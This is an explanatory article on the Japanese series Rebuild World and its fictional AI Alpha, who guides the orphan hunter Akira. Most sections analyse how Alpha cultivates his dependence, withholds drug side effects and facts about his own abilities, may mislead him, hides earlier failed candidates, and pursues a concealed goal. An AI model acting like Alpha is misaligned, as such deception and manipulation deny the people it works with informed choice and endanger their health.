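# Alpha in Rebuild World: a helpful AI guide with hidden goals

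## What is Rebuild World, and who is Alpha?

*Rebuild World* is a Japanese science fiction series by Nahuse. Its hero, Akira, is a homeless orphan who searches the ruins of a lost civilization for things to sell. Alpha, an artificial intelligence that has outlasted that civilization, keeps him alive. Normally only Akira can see or hear her. She trains him and guides him through his fights, and in return he has agreed to conquer a certain ruin for her once he is strong enough. She keeps her reason for wanting it conquered secret. The story began in 2017 as a novel serialized online. Printed novels and a manga followed, and a television anime is forthcoming.

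### Publication and adaptations

Nahuse posted the first instalment of the web novel on 1 February 2017 on Shōsetsuka ni Narō and Kakuyomu, two Japanese websites where amateurs publish fiction. According to the author's biography in the National Diet Library's *リビルドワールド 3上* (2020), a catalogue record for the first half of Volume 3, the story won the grand prize in a contest for new fiction run by Dengeki, a brand of the publisher Kadokawa. The win was Nahuse's debut as a professional author.

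Kadokawa published the first book on 17 May 2019 as a light novel, the Japanese trade name for illustrated popular fiction aimed mainly at young readers. Gin illustrates the series, yish designs its environments and cell its machines. Despite the name, light novels can be long, and the anime historian Jonathan Clements (2023) pointed out in *Books* that the first half of Volume 1 alone runs to 270 pages. Kadokawa splits the longer volumes into parts, so the nine numbered volumes that had appeared by November 2026 fill 16 books, the latest being the third part of Volume 9. J-Novel Club began publishing the English edition digitally in August 2022 and reached Volume 8 Part Two on 30 September 2026, three books behind the Japanese edition.

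The manga, drawn by Kirihito Ayamura, has run in the magazine Dengeki Maoh since July 2019, and J-Novel Club has published it in English since November 2022. It differs from the novels in some details. TV Tropes, a reader-written encyclopedia, gives the example of Akira's battle with a swarm of "cannon insects". In the novel he breaks his leg and needs Old World medicine he had scavenged to recover. In the manga he is unhurt and gives the medicine to the wounded soldiers he was defending, which makes him seem somewhat kinder.

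Hodgkins (2023) reported in *Nahuse's Rebuild World Light Novel Series Gets TV Anime* that the web novel's newest chapter on Shōsetsuka ni Narō at the time was from 2021. The books have continued, with eight released since the start of 2022.

Kadokawa announced the anime in July 2023 at Anime Expo, an American fan convention that Hodgkins was covering. Later that month, it named the main voice actors: Daiki Yamashita as Akira, Yurika Kubo as Alpha and Honoka Inoue as Sheryl, who leads a gang in the slums (Loo, 2023, *Rebuild World TV Anime Unveils Cast*). The main staff and a new promotional image appeared on 3 October 2026. Tsukasa Sakurai is chief director, Shingo Uchida directs, and the studio is RagingBull. There was still no broadcast date, according to Moo (2026), in *Rebuild World TV Anime Unveils New Visual & Staff*. The anime did not air in 2024, contrary to a belief that circulates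 online.

Two measures give an idea of the readership, and both are some years old. The 2020 edition of *Kono Light Novel ga Sugoi!* ("This Light Novel Is Amazing!"), a guidebook from the publisher Takarajimasha, placed the series fifth in its ranking of larger-format books. By July 2023 the series had 750,000 copies in circulation, a figure that BingeSenpai's *Light Novel 'Rebuild World' Gets TV Anime* repeated from the time of the anime announcement. ("In circulation" means copies issued, so actual sales may be lower.)

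### The Old World and the people who live off it

Major plot details follow from here on.

The story takes place long after the collapse of the Old World, a civilization whose technology was so advanced that it can look like magic to the people who now pick through its remains. Hunters earn a living by recovering its surviving objects, called relics, and fighting whatever guards them. According to the synopsis on J-Novel Club's *Rebuild World* page, society is trying to rebuild itself from scraps of knowledge in artifacts it does not understand, so a good find can make a hunter's fortune. Clements notes that the relics also include everyday items such as carrier bags and mugs.

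According to Operation Rainfall's review of the third book, *Rebuild World Volume 2 Part One*, "Old World" covers every era before the present one, and older relics sell for more. The reviewer reasonably infers that civilization has collapsed and rebuilt itself more than once, without ever quite regaining its earlier heights. If so, the ruins date from different eras, and two Old World machines may come from quite different societies. Calling Alpha "an Old World AI" therefore does little to identify who made her or when.

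Corporations now rule through city-states that, according to J-Novel Club, thrive on the debris of the dead civilization and send hunters into the ruins to fetch more of it. Akira lives in the slums outside Kugamayama City, between the city walls and the deadly wasteland. The cities have battle suits, scanners and an internet of their own, a mixture that The OASG's review of *Rebuild World I* found hard to square with the post-apocalyptic scenery. They have no account of how the Old World fell.

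The slums also help protect the city, which Clements singles out as a "wonderfully cynical idea". The corporations hand out free food there to draw the poor to the strip between the wall and the wasteland, so that monsters coming in from the wilderness reach them first. The corporations also leave caches of weapons, which nudge the residents towards hunting as their only way out. Clements complains that Nahuse explains all this in a block of exposition, when the characters could have discovered it for themselves. He is probably right about the drama, but the background is important because it means the corporations were already using Akira before he met Alpha. He thinks of hunting as his own plan, but he is doing roughly what they set out to make boys like him do.

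The work is very likely to kill Akira. The ruins hold automated security systems, war machines still running from an ancient conflict, bioweapons that have kept evolving, and drifting clouds of toxic nanomachines. Other hunters are about as dangerous, and so is the walk home. After Akira collects a meagre payment for his first haul, a group of thugs tries to rob him, and he suffers a wound in the fight that could have killed him.

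The alternative, though, is the life he already has. In a scene that Clements praises, Akira remarks on how refreshed and energetic he feels, and Alpha tells him that this is just what it feels like to be human. He had been malnourished and stressed all his life and thought that was normal. He is not a special case. Operation Rainfall points to a side story about Airi, another young hunter with a similar background.

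### Akira

The first book opens with Akira in the jaws of a mutant dog. He is a child of unstated age, without schooling or family. He has gone into the Kuzusuhara ruins near the slums badly armed and with little idea of what he is looking for. He trusts almost nobody. Early on he saves the lives of two hunters, Elena and Sara, and keeps quiet about it even when he meets them again. According to TV Tropes, he tells them only after they have returned the favour and let him recover at their house. They become friends of a sort, as does Shizuka, who runs a weapons shop. He can kill without much hesitation and then fret over how to repay a small debt. The OASG's reviewer found this hard to follow, and noted that Alpha also cannot work out why he chooses violence on one occasion and helps a stranger on the next.

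### Alpha

On that first trip into the ruins, Akira meets Alpha, a naked young woman surrounded by light, whom he cannot touch. She is cheerful, vain and very well informed. She teases him constantly and soon tells him that he would be dead without her. TV Tropes' *Rebuild World Alpha*, a page compiled by readers, explains that she appeared naked because that was the quickest way to get a reaction from anyone who could see her, and so to find such a person. Clements says she has learned how to hook a teenage boy, which is compatible with that explanation. Hunters who work in Kuzusuhara tell stories of a "Tempting Specter" there, a beautiful apparition that lures people in, and the first book's English title, *The Alluring Specter*, evidently refers to her.

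In the story, Alpha is an AI from the Old World with no body. She is not a ghost, although the publisher's blurbs use the word "ghostly". Akira sees her through augmented reality, which adds images and sound to what a person perceives. Real augmented reality needs a screen or a pair of glasses, but Alpha sends the sensory information straight to Akira's brain, which lays it over his view of the world. He sees her standing in the room and hears her voice, and according to TV Tropes he can even "feel" her touch.

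Because Alpha is only an image, she can change her clothes or figure in an instant, and she usually floats. When Akira once asks why she bothers to step around people in a crowd, she walks through them instead, and the sight makes him sick. She has no biological sex but prefers that people refer to her as a woman. Akira can talk to her without speaking aloud, so he doesn't have to appear to talk to himself in public, but bystanders still notice him turning to look at nothing.

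Through the same channel that carries her image, Alpha can put a map and warnings of approaching enemies into Akira's field of view, magnify distant objects, and show him the outlines of people behind walls. She cannot pick anything up, so to act on the physical world she needs either a person who will follow her instructions or a machine she can control. She is good at breaking into machines, and she drives Akira's vehicles. Once he owns a powered suit (a wearable frame that multiplies his strength), she can move the suit with him inside it, but only within the limits of what his body can take. J-Novel Club's synopsis of one fight raises the question of whether he will win before her superhuman manoeuvres wreck him.

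Alpha can also deceive machines. When Akira fights Nelia, a cyborg who has turned to stealing relics, Alpha makes herself show up on electronic sensors as a second hunter, then appears to be cut in half and die. Nelia lowers her guard and comes in close to finish Akira off.

Her powers have limits. Her scanning works best in Kuzusuhara, where Akira found her, and worst underground in unfamiliar ruins. She judges whether people are honest from their faces and vital signs, but this works poorly on cyborgs. When a giant snake swallows Akira whole, she cannot help him.

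It is less clear who built her. Clements suspected that she was some sort of military relic, like the war machines around her, but he was guessing from those machines and reviewing only the first book. She is certainly not the only surviving AI. TV Tropes describes her as slightly better than two others, Tsubaki and Alice, because it says they slaughter people without hesitation.

### Why Akira can see her

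Large parts of the Old World's digital networks are still online. The official translation calls these networks the Old Domain, and calls people who can connect to them naturally, without a device, Old Domain users (旧領域接続者, roughly "one who connects to the old domain"). Akira is one of these people. His brain is naturally compatible with the network, which is how Alpha's signal reaches him. According to TV Tropes, this was his only outstanding talent when she found him.

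Old Domain users vary in how strongly they are connected. Operation Rainfall contrasts Akira, whose link is strong enough to deal easily with an entity like Alpha, with Katsuya, a young hunter from a syndicate called Druncam who becomes Akira's rival. Katsuya becomes an Old Domain user during the third book, but the signs are faint. His aim improves under stress, and he can sense when someone is in danger. The book doesn't make clear how far his connection goes.

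Old Domain users can see Alpha only if she chooses to show herself to them. TV Tropes adds that special equipment can stand in for the natural ability. The OASG says that only Akira can see and hear her, which is usually true, and Alpha keeps it that way. But she sometimes lets others see her when she needs a distraction, and the legend of the Tempting Specter probably wouldn't exist if nobody else had ever seen her.

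Because other people cannot see Alpha, they give Akira sole credit when he, an underfed boy from the slums, shoots with seemingly impossible accuracy and survives fights that should have killed him. His rival Katsuya, who does not know how much help Akira is getting, takes increasing risks to match him. Akira's friends Elena, Sara and Shizuka are experienced and give him sound advice about weapons and work, but in the early volumes they cannot question what Alpha tells him because they do not know that anyone else is advising him.

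## How does Alpha make Akira rely on her?

### The first meeting and the bargain

Akira already needs help when he meets Alpha. He is malnourished, untrained and poorly armed, and according to J-Novel Club he would be lucky to get out of the ruins alive. Alpha appears, naked and glowing, and offers him a deal. According to The OASG, she will train him, equip him, and analyse situations for him in and out of battle, in return for his conquering a certain ruin.

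Operation Rainfall's *Rebuild World Volume 1 Part One* (2025) describes Akira as still full of fear and doubt after meeting Alpha, though more determined than before. He accepts her offer anyway, without finding out why she wants the ruin conquered. Two books later, Operation Rainfall still described what Akira would owe for her help as "yet untold".

Alpha and Akira need each other. Alpha has no body, so she can't conquer anything without a hunter, and according to J-Novel Club's synopsis, she trains Akira to become one for her. But Akira's need is much more urgent. He might die within hours without her help, while she has outlasted an entire civilization and could probably wait for somebody else.

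Clements instead says that Alpha is collecting Old World artefacts for an unspecified purpose and needs a human to fetch them. The publisher's synopses mention only that she needs a hunter, so they don't settle the matter, but The OASG's version is very likely right. Akira sells the relics he finds and spends the money on better equipment, which would make little sense if Alpha were collecting them. Operation Rainfall, whose reviewer followed the series for several books, also says that Alpha wants a single future task in return. Clements was reviewing only the first half of Volume 1, in which Alpha sets Akira missions in the ruins, and he probably mistook the way the pair raise money for the purpose of the partnership.

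Alpha's honesty with Akira varies a good deal with the kind of help she gives. She might withhold something he would want to know, mislead him by using true statements or appearances to give him a false belief, or lie by telling him something she believes is false. The reviewers give good evidence that she withholds things from him and some evidence that she misleads him, but no example of her lying to him.

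### Saving his life, and mentioning it

According to Clements, Alpha saves Akira's life twice early in their partnership and is open about it. In return, she gets a hunter who feels he owes her.

Akira probably feels this debt more than most people would, since he worries about even small ones. Operation Rainfall's *Rebuild World Volume 1 Part Two* (2025) describes a scene in which Elena and Sara thank him for rescuing them. He feels guilty because he acted out of a desire to kill their captors, not concern for the women, and doesn't think he has earned their thanks. Because he takes debts so seriously, he is unlikely to leave Alpha, who has saved him twice.

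Alpha's reminders are true, but she omits her own reasons for keeping Akira alive, which makes the rescues look more generous than they were. Akira could work this out, since he knows from their bargain that she wants a hunter.

### Maps and warnings

Alpha's map and her warnings of approaching enemies make her what Clements calls a "god's-eye presence", an effect he compares to a game. The OASG adds that she calculates escape routes and runs simulations. This help is very useful to a boy with no education or experience, and it gives Alpha a lot of influence over where he goes.

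Akira can check some of what Alpha tells him. If she warns him about a monster behind a wall and one comes out, he knows she was right. But he can't tell when she leaves something out, such as a safer route. The more often her warnings are correct, the less reason he has to wonder what she hasn't told him.

In Volume 6 Part One, according to J-Novel Club, Alpha guides Akira to an Old World city deep in the Kuzusuhara ruins. There he meets Tsubaki, the AI that manages the area, who seems to hold a grudge against Alpha. If Alpha knew about the grudge and didn't tell Akira beforehand, she withheld something important, even if all her directions were accurate.

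### The robbery

Alpha's influence on Akira is easiest to follow in an episode where she gives him good advice and, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't deceive him.

Akira risks his life in the ruins and sells what he finds for a meagre sum, but keeps some packs of medicine because Alpha advised him to. Clements calls this medicine "quasi-magical". Thugs then attack him for the money. He fights them off, but suffers a wound that would have killed him without the medicine.

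Keeping the packs was not an obvious choice for someone as poor as Akira. The OASG describes the medicine as rare, so he could presumably have sold it. Alpha had a better idea than he did of how soon he might need it. She didn't have to foresee this particular robbery, since hunters often get hurt.

Alpha's advice saves Akira's life, and she keeps her hunter. He was in no position to judge that advice, but it worked, so it makes sense for him to follow her next piece of advice too, even when he can't see the point of it. This fits The OASG's observation that he soon puts his full trust in Alpha, even though he may not fully understand why. Good advice makes him depend on her more, whether she gives it out of kindness or because she wants him dependent.

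The lesson is an inference, because the book spends little time on what Akira thinks about the episode. Clements complains that Nahuse tells the whole episode in about as many words as Clements needs to summarise it, and thinks it would have made good drama.

Violence from other people also leaves Akira with fewer people he might listen to. According to J-Novel Club, in the second volume of the manga he has learned that other hunters can be as deadly as anything in the wasteland, and he is more determined than ever to work alone. He still has Alpha with him when he does.

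### Training

Alpha trains Akira hard, which she would have no reason to do if she wanted only to keep him helpless. The OASG's reviewer liked that Akira receives a great power but still has to work and can't just rely on it.

As Akira learns to handle weapons in the first volume, he also discovers how badly prepared he is, so training doesn't make him feel independent, at least at first. Volume 2 Part One opens with him going to an abandoned Old World suburb to practise, because he now understands how weak he is without Alpha's direct support. As he improves, he also sees more clearly what Alpha's help adds to his own abilities.

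Akira does improve, though. According to J-Novel Club, by Volume 6 Part Two Katsuya's teammate Yumina is mastering a skill she learned from Akira, controlling her own sense of time. He could hardly have taught it to her if only Alpha knew how to do it. By Volume 7 he has reached hunter rank 50 and is outgrowing Kugamayama City. Alpha is getting the capable hunter she bargained for, and she was open about wanting one.

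### Taking over in a fight

Alpha's help in combat is more intrusive, since she can move Akira's powered suit while he is wearing it, which may injure him.

The fights in Volume 2 Part Two show why Akira puts up with this. A relic thief called Yajima tries to get him to lower his guard and then kill him. The attack fails, and two other hunters, Reina and her bodyguard Shiori, arrive to find Akira pointing a rifle at an injured man. Yajima takes Reina hostage. If Akira gives in to his demands, he will die, and if he refuses, Shiori will turn on him to protect Reina. Then Yajima's partners join in. In the manga, Nelia attacks Akira with a blade in a ruined skyscraper while Kain waits outside with enough firepower to vaporize him. Operation Rainfall's *Rebuild World Revengeware*, a review of Volume 2 Part Two, notes that Akira has to rely on Alpha more than ever. He would be foolish to refuse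 her help just to avoid straining his muscles.

Winning this way leads Akira into more dangerous work. Other people credit him with what he and Alpha did together, so they offer him jobs that suit the pair of them but would probably kill him on his own. This is how he ended up in the tunnels. Kugamayama City wanted to set up a base in a nearby ruin and offered him a week-long contract because of his record. He was reluctant but accepted at Alpha's urging. Alpha wasn't the only one pressuring him; Operation Rainfall's later review describes him as having been coerced into the contract. One task after another turned into an emergency that he survived only with Alpha's support. She could benefit from all this without having planned it. Each success brings Akira better pay and equipment, but also harder work for which he needs her again.

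The same book has the clearest case of Alpha withholding information from Akira. She often has him take medicines before and during combat. Later in the volume, he learns that she had not told him everything about their effects or about his health, which was worse than she had let on. He needs serious medical treatment to reverse the damage.

Operation Rainfall's reviewer says that Alpha has "clearly lied through omission", and wonders whether she, or any AI, can tell an outright lie. Keeping quiet about side effects is certainly withholding, but it isn't strictly a lie, because she needn't have said anything she believed to be false. If she also encouraged Akira to think he was in good health, it was misleading too.

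The medicines helped Akira keep fighting when stopping could have meant death. Alpha also benefited, because she gained a hunter who took them without asking many questions. His lack of questions is understandable after the robbery, since the medicine she had told him to keep had saved his life.

Akira reacts mildly to the news. The reviewer had expected something more emotional, perhaps the start of a real conflict between the two, but Akira is soon reminded how much he needs Alpha to survive, and the story moves on. According to the same review, he still doesn't entirely trust her, while according to The OASG, he trusts her fully by the end of Volume 1. Both can be right, because he trusts Alpha to know where the enemy is and what he should do about it, but is less sure what she is up to. He can depend on her completely without working that out, and he has no time to think about it in the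 middle of a fight.

### Her appearance

Clements treats Alpha's nakedness as a hook for a teenage boy. But the OASG's reviewer found it "unnerving" that Alpha, even if she is only a program, asks Akira, a child of uncertain age, whether he prefers her with or without clothing.

Alpha's flirting doesn't seem to give her much control over Akira, because he is mostly immune to it. Her nudity had probably served its main purpose once it got his attention in the ruins. Afterwards, her manner gives him some cheerful company and helps her have a more relaxed relationship with someone who distrusts nearly everybody.

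Akira knows that Alpha is an AI without a body, but her looks and manner might still mislead him about what she feels. Operation Rainfall's reviewer remarks that she can seem more human than Akira does, and regards her compassion, friendliness and flirtatiousness as mimicry, performed to gain control over him. The reviewer has good reason to call it a performance, since Alpha plainly chooses how she comes across. The claim that she has no real feelings behind it is harder to establish, because people who act friendly to get something from someone sometimes like that person too.

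### A companion nobody else can hear

Clements points out that Alpha also gives Akira someone to talk to, a less glamorous reason to keep her around. In the first chapter he has a habit of talking to himself, which he loses when she arrives. Constant company must matter a great deal to a boy so alone. Alpha benefits because she is always there when he has to decide something, and his human friends usually aren't.

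Alpha's invisibility also cuts Akira off from other people in small ways. When Reina and Shiori find him standing over Yajima, the only witness who could back up his story is Alpha, whom they can't see or hear. Akira knows that others can't perceive her, so she isn't deceiving him here, but she is again the only one on his side.

Elena and Sara are the most likely to change this. While looking after Akira in Volume 1 Part Two, they essentially realise that he can connect to the Old Domain, and they become protective of him. They don't necessarily know about Alpha, but they are closer to the secret than anyone else. Operation Rainfall suggests that the two may become foils to Alpha's schemes in the next book, because their concern for Akira is genuine. Alpha hasn't managed to isolate him, if that is what she wants. In J-Novel Club's synopsis of Volume 3 Part One, he must trust his allies more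 to profit from a ruin he has found.

### Is this just mentoring?

Much of what Alpha does is what any good coach would do, and the OASG's reviewer fairly calls her an "amazing assistant-slash-coach". Beginners depend on their teachers, particularly in dangerous work, and teachers usually expect something in return. Alpha told Akira at the start that she wanted something. With her help, he becomes far stronger, richer and better fed.

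Clements says Alpha needs a "human meat-puppet", a phrase that also exaggerates how much control she has. Akira makes a deal to protect Sheryl, which drags him into conflict with rival gang bosses and doesn't obviously help conquer a ruin. He can also ignore Alpha altogether. In a later manga volume he chases a thief in a blind rage, Katsuya takes the thief's side, and Akira becomes so furious that "not even Alpha can rein him in", according to *Rebuild World (Manga)*, the e-book shop BookWalker's description of the volume. He isn't wearing his powered suit at the time, which may matter because without it she can only talk to him.

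It is harder to say how independent Akira becomes. He has skills he can teach others, but he still relies heavily on equipment. When Old World machines destroy all of it in Volume 6 Part Two, he can't hunt relics until he replaces it. This is partly because hunting requires expensive guns, which isn't Alpha's fault.

Alpha seems to be managing Akira as well as teaching him. Operation Rainfall's first review notes that she finds his moral code difficult to "predict and adjust for". "Adjust for" suggests that she treats his conscience as a complication in her plans, though a teacher might also want to understand a difficult pupil. By the third book, the same reviewer thinks she is ready to shape him into a pawn. Her pressure on him to take the city contract fits this reading, but she could also be a coach who thinks her pupil is ready for a bigger job.

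In most of these cases, Alpha would behave in much the same way whether or not she cared about Akira, because she needs a strong, living hunter and he wants to be one. Her helpfulness is very weak evidence about her motives when their interests coincide. Cases where their interests conflict are more informative, and the best example in the early volumes is the medicine.

Alpha didn't tell Akira what the drug was doing to him, and he found out only when he needed treatment. One can defend her for giving it to him, since he might not have survived some of his fights without it, and his death would have helped neither of them. But this doesn't explain why she kept quiet about its effects when she could have told him between fights. Considering the alternatives, he would quite possibly have gone on taking it. He might also have refused the next dose, or turned down the next job until he had seen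 a doctor. Alpha made that choice for him, which a good mentor would not have done.

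## What is Alpha hiding, and how do readers explain it?

Akira eventually finds out about the medicine. Alpha has apparently offered the bargain to other people before him, and she has kept that from him too.

### The earlier candidates

Durask, a member of J-Novel Club's forum, wrote that Akira is the 499th person Alpha has approached with the contract, that Akira doesn't know this, and that things "apparently" went badly for the other 498. The post opens a thread asking the company to license the series, so it predates the official English translation. The exact figure is one reader's report. Durask didn't say which chapter it came from, and although nobody in the thread disputed it, the others had come to ask for a translation, not to check plot details.

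The general claim is easier to believe. The legend of the Tempting Specter suggests that other people have seen Alpha in Kuzusuhara, and her naked first appearance makes more sense if she was looking for candidates in general rather than for Akira.

durask's wording leaves a lot open. The 498 could include people who turned Alpha down. Others may have died in training, died in the ruin she wants conquered, or broken with her and lost her protection. These possibilities reflect on her very differently. If most of them died as beginners, the number mainly shows how dangerous hunting is, and Akira was about to die that way without her. If they died at the ruin, she is preparing him for something that nobody has survived. If she abandoned or killed some of them, he has reason to fear her as well as the ruin.

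### Seeing past Alpha's manner

Readers can know more than Akira because Nahuse doesn't keep to Akira's point of view. Clements considers this a fault. He suggests Nahuse could have told the whole story through Akira, in the language of an illiterate boy who knows nothing of his world's history, or through Alpha, a nearly omniscient AI who has to make do with an unskilled teenager. Instead, he complains, Nahuse "blunders" between gritty scenes in the ruins and long explanations of how the world got that way.

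Clements has a point about the prose, but having either Akira or Alpha narrate would have made Alpha's secret harder to write. If Akira told the story, readers would know her mostly by her teasing and good advice, and would learn about the earlier candidates only when he did. If Alpha told it, Nahuse would have to reveal what she wants or have her avoid thinking about it for 16 books. A narrator who can leave Akira's side can mention what Alpha expects of him without revealing her purpose.

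A good example is how Alpha teaches Akira to speed up his perception, so that a few seconds feel much longer. Some hunters use a drug or a brain implant for this, but she trains him to do it without either. According to TV Tropes' *Akira*, she expects him to need six months, but doesn't tell him because she wants to see whether he will beat her estimate. He manages it within weeks, inside a giant snake that has swallowed him, when she had thought he was certain to die without her help.

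Readers learn that Alpha is running a small experiment on Akira, who sees her only as a demanding coach. This particular experiment isn't very sinister, since teachers often keep low expectations to themselves. But it shows that Alpha can privately test Akira while encouraging him, and that her predictions about him can be badly wrong.

Operation Rainfall's reviewer also dislikes how much Nahuse explains, including what the characters think and feel. These explanations may be clumsy, but they let readers compare Alpha's friendly manner with what she is calculating. Nahuse still doesn't reveal her final aim.

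### What Akira doesn't know about himself

Alpha was slow to tell Akira that he is an Old Domain user. Shizuka, who runs the weapons shop, worked it out before he knew, according to TV Tropes' *Characters / Rebuild World Major Cast*. She told only Sara, because she feared what people might do to him if they found out.

Her caution was sensible. Shirou, another Old Domain user, grew up in secret facilities belonging to the corporation Sakashita Heavy Industries. It kept him in luxury because he was its most talented user, but he still had to escape from his guards to leave. Akira had the same kind of ability and for some time didn't know he needed to hide it. Alpha may have had reasons for waiting to tell him, but her silence put him at greater risk of giving himself away.

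Alpha explains Akira's bad luck by telling him that he used up a lifetime's luck when he met her. He half believes it and starts doing good deeds to "earn some of my luck back". TV Tropes, however, attributes his trouble with monsters to signals he unconsciously sends out as an Old Domain user. These signals attract monsters even through the colourless mist that muffles ordinary noise and movement, and they also make people distrust him.

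If Alpha already knew about the signals when she made the remark, she was misleading him, even if playfully. She probably did know, since she understands his connection far better than he does, but this isn't certain. TV Tropes also draws on both the web novel and the books, which differ in places.

The signals can also carry Akira's feelings into other people without his noticing. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Rebuild World*, a page of readers' opinions and theories, reinterprets chapter 24 of the web novel on this basis. In that chapter, Alpha encourages Akira while he deals with Sheryl, the young gang leader who later falls in love with him. The contributors now think he was unknowingly brainwashing her, with Alpha egging him on, though the scene can look sweet on a first reading.

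This is an interpretation, and Sheryl has ordinary reasons to love Akira, who helped her when everybody else in the slums was avoiding her. But Alpha does take an interest in Sheryl, and once told her in a dream to stop whining about the possibility of Akira leaving her. Alpha can therefore communicate with at least one person besides Akira, and is willing to meddle in his relationships without going through him.

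### Clues in the later volumes

The books give more hints about Old World AIs in general than about Alpha's own plan. In Volume 2 Part One, Akira's rival Katsuya has what J-Novel Club calls "a mysterious encounter of his own". The phrase "of his own" suggests a parallel with Akira's first meeting with Alpha.

TV Tropes mentions that an AI secretly followed Katsuya, and he very likely met it in this scene. So Alpha is not the only AI interested in a young Old Domain user. It is much harder to tell from the encounter whether the other AI is her ally, is her competitor, or wants something unrelated. If it was preparing Katsuya for a job, it lost him when Akira later killed him.

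Carol, a hunter who trades in secrets, has a similar story in chapter 271 of the web novel. She is an Old Domain user too, and her connection gave her terrible headaches until she made a deal with an AI whose words she couldn't make out. TV Tropes speculates that this AI might still be following her, as one followed Katsuya. There is no evidence that it was Alpha, but Akira is evidently not the only desperate person to whom an AI has offered relief on unclear terms.

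Volume 6 Part One introduces Tsubaki, the AI who seems to hold a grudge against Alpha. Its English subtitle is *The AI Overseer*. RanobeDB's *Revision 2 of Rebuild World* (2024) lists the Japanese subtitle as 統治系管理人格, roughly "governing-type administrative personality". So Tsubaki has an official function, which she still performs long after the civilization that built her city collapsed.

Tsubaki's grudge strongly suggests that she and Alpha have dealt with each other before, and makes it unlikely that the surviving AIs are all working together. Alpha may have a function of her own, and her request may be part of it, but we can't tell from Tsubaki's job title. The visit doesn't seem to complete the bargain, because Akira continues to hunt with Alpha's help afterwards. J-Novel Club's synopsis of Volume 6 Part Two turns to Katsuya, Yumina and a power struggle among the city's leaders, without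 mentioning what Alpha wants.

Nahuse may have revealed more in Volume 9, which appeared in Japanese in 2025 and 2026. The English edition hasn't reached it, so any revelations remain unconfirmed in English. For now, it is best to treat Alpha's purpose as unknown. The story establishes that she wants a particular ruin conquered and won't tell Akira why. It only suggests that her reason goes back to the Old World.

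### What readers make of her

Several people who have written about Alpha think she is using Akira. Clements says she needs a human to do her bidding, and TV Tropes repeatedly calls Akira her unwitting pawn. The novels contain plenty of support for this reading. For example, according to TV Tropes, Alpha regards Elena and Sara as threats to her control over Akira, though the two women don't know she exists.

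When Elena and Sara side with Katsuya in an argument, Akira turns cold towards them, and months later they are still trying to repair the friendship. TV Tropes blames Alpha. This seems to be the quarrel over the thief, in which Alpha couldn't calm Akira down, so she probably used his anger rather than causing it. Even so, a friend would have wanted the three of them to make up.

The same reading would also explain some of her flirting. Alpha treats it as training, and cheers when Akira ignores women who try to seduce him for his secrets. His resistance protects him and makes it harder for anyone else to gain her kind of influence over him.

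Calling Akira expendable goes a step further. The earlier candidates are the best evidence for this, since Alpha evidently carried on after losing them and could presumably look for a 500th. However, she doesn't treat him as easy to replace. She works hard to make him stronger and teaches him an ability he can use to survive when she can't help. If 498 people have already failed her, she has every reason to look after one who is doing well. She may be ready to lose him at the ruin itself, but her care for him before then doesn't show whether she is.

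A fan who made a chatbot of Alpha, Caveduck's *Alpha (Rebuild World)* (June 2026), takes a different view. In a long description of her personality, the fan presents her as charming but secretly manipulative, and adds that she considers herself neither evil nor benevolent. In this account, she values the people she works with but sacrifices one of them if her mission requires it.

In the accompanying notes on the setting, the fan says some AIs still pursue objectives from before the collapse, and asks whether humanity is unknowingly helping the Old World rebuild itself. On this reading, Alpha is carrying out old instructions, with little malice or affection. That explains her patience, and why she can be so helpful without telling Akira what the help is for. Tsubaki, who still manages her city, shows that an Old World AI can keep doing a job after the society that needed it is gone.

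The reading that Alpha is following orders explains her secrecy less well. She could tell Akira what her orders were, unless they were secret or he would object to them. This reading also doesn't explain who gave the orders or why Tsubaki would resent Alpha. The fan's chatbot isn't evidence for the plot, because a chatbot needs a definite personality and the fan had to decide questions that Nahuse leaves open.

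Clements's guess that Alpha is a military relic could fit with this, because she might still be following an army's instructions after the army is gone. It would also explain why she is skilled in combat and why she is in a ruin full of war machines. But the later books make the guess less convincing. Tsubaki manages a city, so an AI in Kuzusuhara need not be a weapon, and anyone who wanted Akira to conquer a dangerous ruin would have to teach him to fight. Even if Clements is right about Alpha's origin, Alpha could have acquired a different aim since then.

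TV Tropes reports that some fans who know only the manga like to imagine Alpha and Akira as a couple, which can put off people who have read about her "more duplicitous actions" in the novels. The manga may make her seem kinder because it can show her smiling without explaining what she is thinking. Those fans may also not have reached the worst scenes. They can enjoy the idea of a romance without believing that she is falling in love.

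The chatbot's author comes closer to saying Alpha has feelings, giving her a "subtle fondness" for her partners that never overrides the mission. A few small moments fit this. Alpha is frustrated when Sara jokingly offers to show Akira her breasts. She also remarks that Akira looks sweet when he is asleep, now that he has a safe bed and no longer sleeps with one eye open. This remark sounds like affection, and she gains no obvious advantage by making it.

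Her irritation with Sara is weaker evidence. She could be jealous that another woman has Akira's attention, but the chatbot's author explains Alpha's possessiveness as a dislike of influences she can't control. Even if she is fond of Akira, she could still be using him. To show that attachment had changed what Alpha wants, Nahuse would have to write a situation in which she could advance her mission at Akira's expense and chooses not to.

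### Did Akira know what he was agreeing to?

Akira accepts the bargain openly and benefits enormously. In the novel, according to TV Tropes, he agrees readily, especially after Alpha gives him a trial run of her support. In the manga, he is more suspicious and refuses at first. The trial lets him judge her help fairly, but he learns nothing from it about the job he will owe her in return.

Akira's consent is informed only if he knows the facts that could reasonably change his mind. He could in principle agree to conquer a ruin without knowing why Alpha wants it done, just as a builder can agree to put up a wall without hearing why the customer wants it. Alpha is open about wanting the ruin conquered, and Akira can see that she hasn't given a reason.

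But a builder would certainly want to know that the last 498 builders had come to harm working on the same wall. If durask is right about Akira's predecessors, this is the most serious gap in what Akira knows, because it directly affects his chances of surviving and he can't ask about people he has never heard of.

Alpha's purpose matters too, because conquering an Old World ruin could affect many people besides Akira. When a gang member tried to blackmail Akira by threatening Shizuka, Elena and Sara, Akira shot him dead on the spot. He would surely refuse to help with a plan that put them in danger, but he has no way of finding out whether Alpha's plan would.

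He was also in a weak position to bargain. He was no more than 14 or 15, according to TV Tropes, couldn't read, and had been a hunter for one day. But Alpha didn't make him poor, and turning her down would have left him no worse off than he had been that morning.

Akira would probably have agreed even if Alpha had told him everything. He was likely to die soon without her, and a dangerous job some years away may have seemed acceptable. But this doesn't excuse her silence. If he had known about the other candidates, he could have asked what killed them and what she meant to do differently. He could also have accepted the training and put off his decision about the ruin, although Alpha might not have agreed to that.

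Akira does learn more about some of the risks. Alpha removes the safety limits on his powered suits, which hurts so much that he keeps begging her to go easier. Kanae, one of Reina's bodyguards, also rants at him for recklessly pushing a suit like that and relying on medicine to repair the damage. He carries on anyway, which is his choice to make.

He is less well informed about slowing down time. His frequent use of the ability turns out to have caused some brain damage, which an unusually powerful Old World medicine later heals. It isn't clear whether Alpha foresaw the damage. If she did, she should have told him before she started the lessons, when he could still have chosen the drug or the implant, or gone without the ability.

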